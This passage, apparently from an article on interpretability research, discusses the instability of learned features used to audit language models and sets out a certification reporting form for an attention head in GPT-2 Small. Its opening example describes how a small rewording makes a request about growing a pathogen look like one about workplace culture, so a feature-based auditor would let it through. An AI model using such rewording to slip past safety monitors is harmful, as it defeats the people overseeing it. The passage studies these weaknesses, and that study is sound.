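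In one example, the features initially suggest that a request is about growing a pathogen. After a small change in wording, they suggest it is about workplace culture, so an auditor who relied on them would let the request through. Part of this instability may come from the language models themselves.

Ladner and Althoff also cite evidence that features in randomly initialised models get label scores similar to those in trained models, and that training the same kind of replacement network twice can produce different features. Even a replacement that reproduces the model accurately may have no feature for some unsafe behaviour. These scores come from the prompts tested. With random sampling, they could support a statistical claim about similar prompts, but they don't guarantee anything about a prompt chosen to cause a failure.

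### A reporting form

A short form, like the one below for an attention head in GPT-2 Small, makes it easier to see what a certificate covers. Earlier researchers had identified heads 1 and 10 in the first layer as *duplicate-token heads*, which attend from a repeated word to its earlier occurrence. Zhang and colleagues tested both heads on 60 sentences in which a name appears twice. At a radius of 0.0005, they certified that head 10 had a stable focus on all 60 sentences, but could certify this for head 1 on only a single sentence.

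| Field | Entry for head 10 |
|---|---|
| Claim | At the second occurrence of the name, the token that gets the most attention stays the same. |
| Domain | 60 listed sentences. Each number in the embeddings may change by up to 0.0005, which is too little to replace a word. |
| Tolerance | The top token may not change, but its share of the attention may. |
| Patching | None. The claim concerns a head in the intact network. |
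| Verifier and timeouts | The researchers' own bound-propagation method, which needs no sampled error estimate in the first layer. All 60 cases certified, so no timeouts affect the result. |
| Size and lower bound | One of 144 heads. No claim that the head is sufficient for any behaviour, and no lower bound. |
| Confidence | Proof for the 60 sentences, provided the software is correct and rounding does not matter. For other sentences, no guarantee. |

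The researchers constructed the 60 sentences from a pattern, so the result can be generalised at most to sentences built in the same way. If the sentences had been a random sample, the result would also show, at 95 per cent confidence, that the same holds for at least 95 per cent of similar sentences. The domain entry matters most here, because the method still certifies 95 per cent of the sentences at a radius of 0.001 but none at 0.002.
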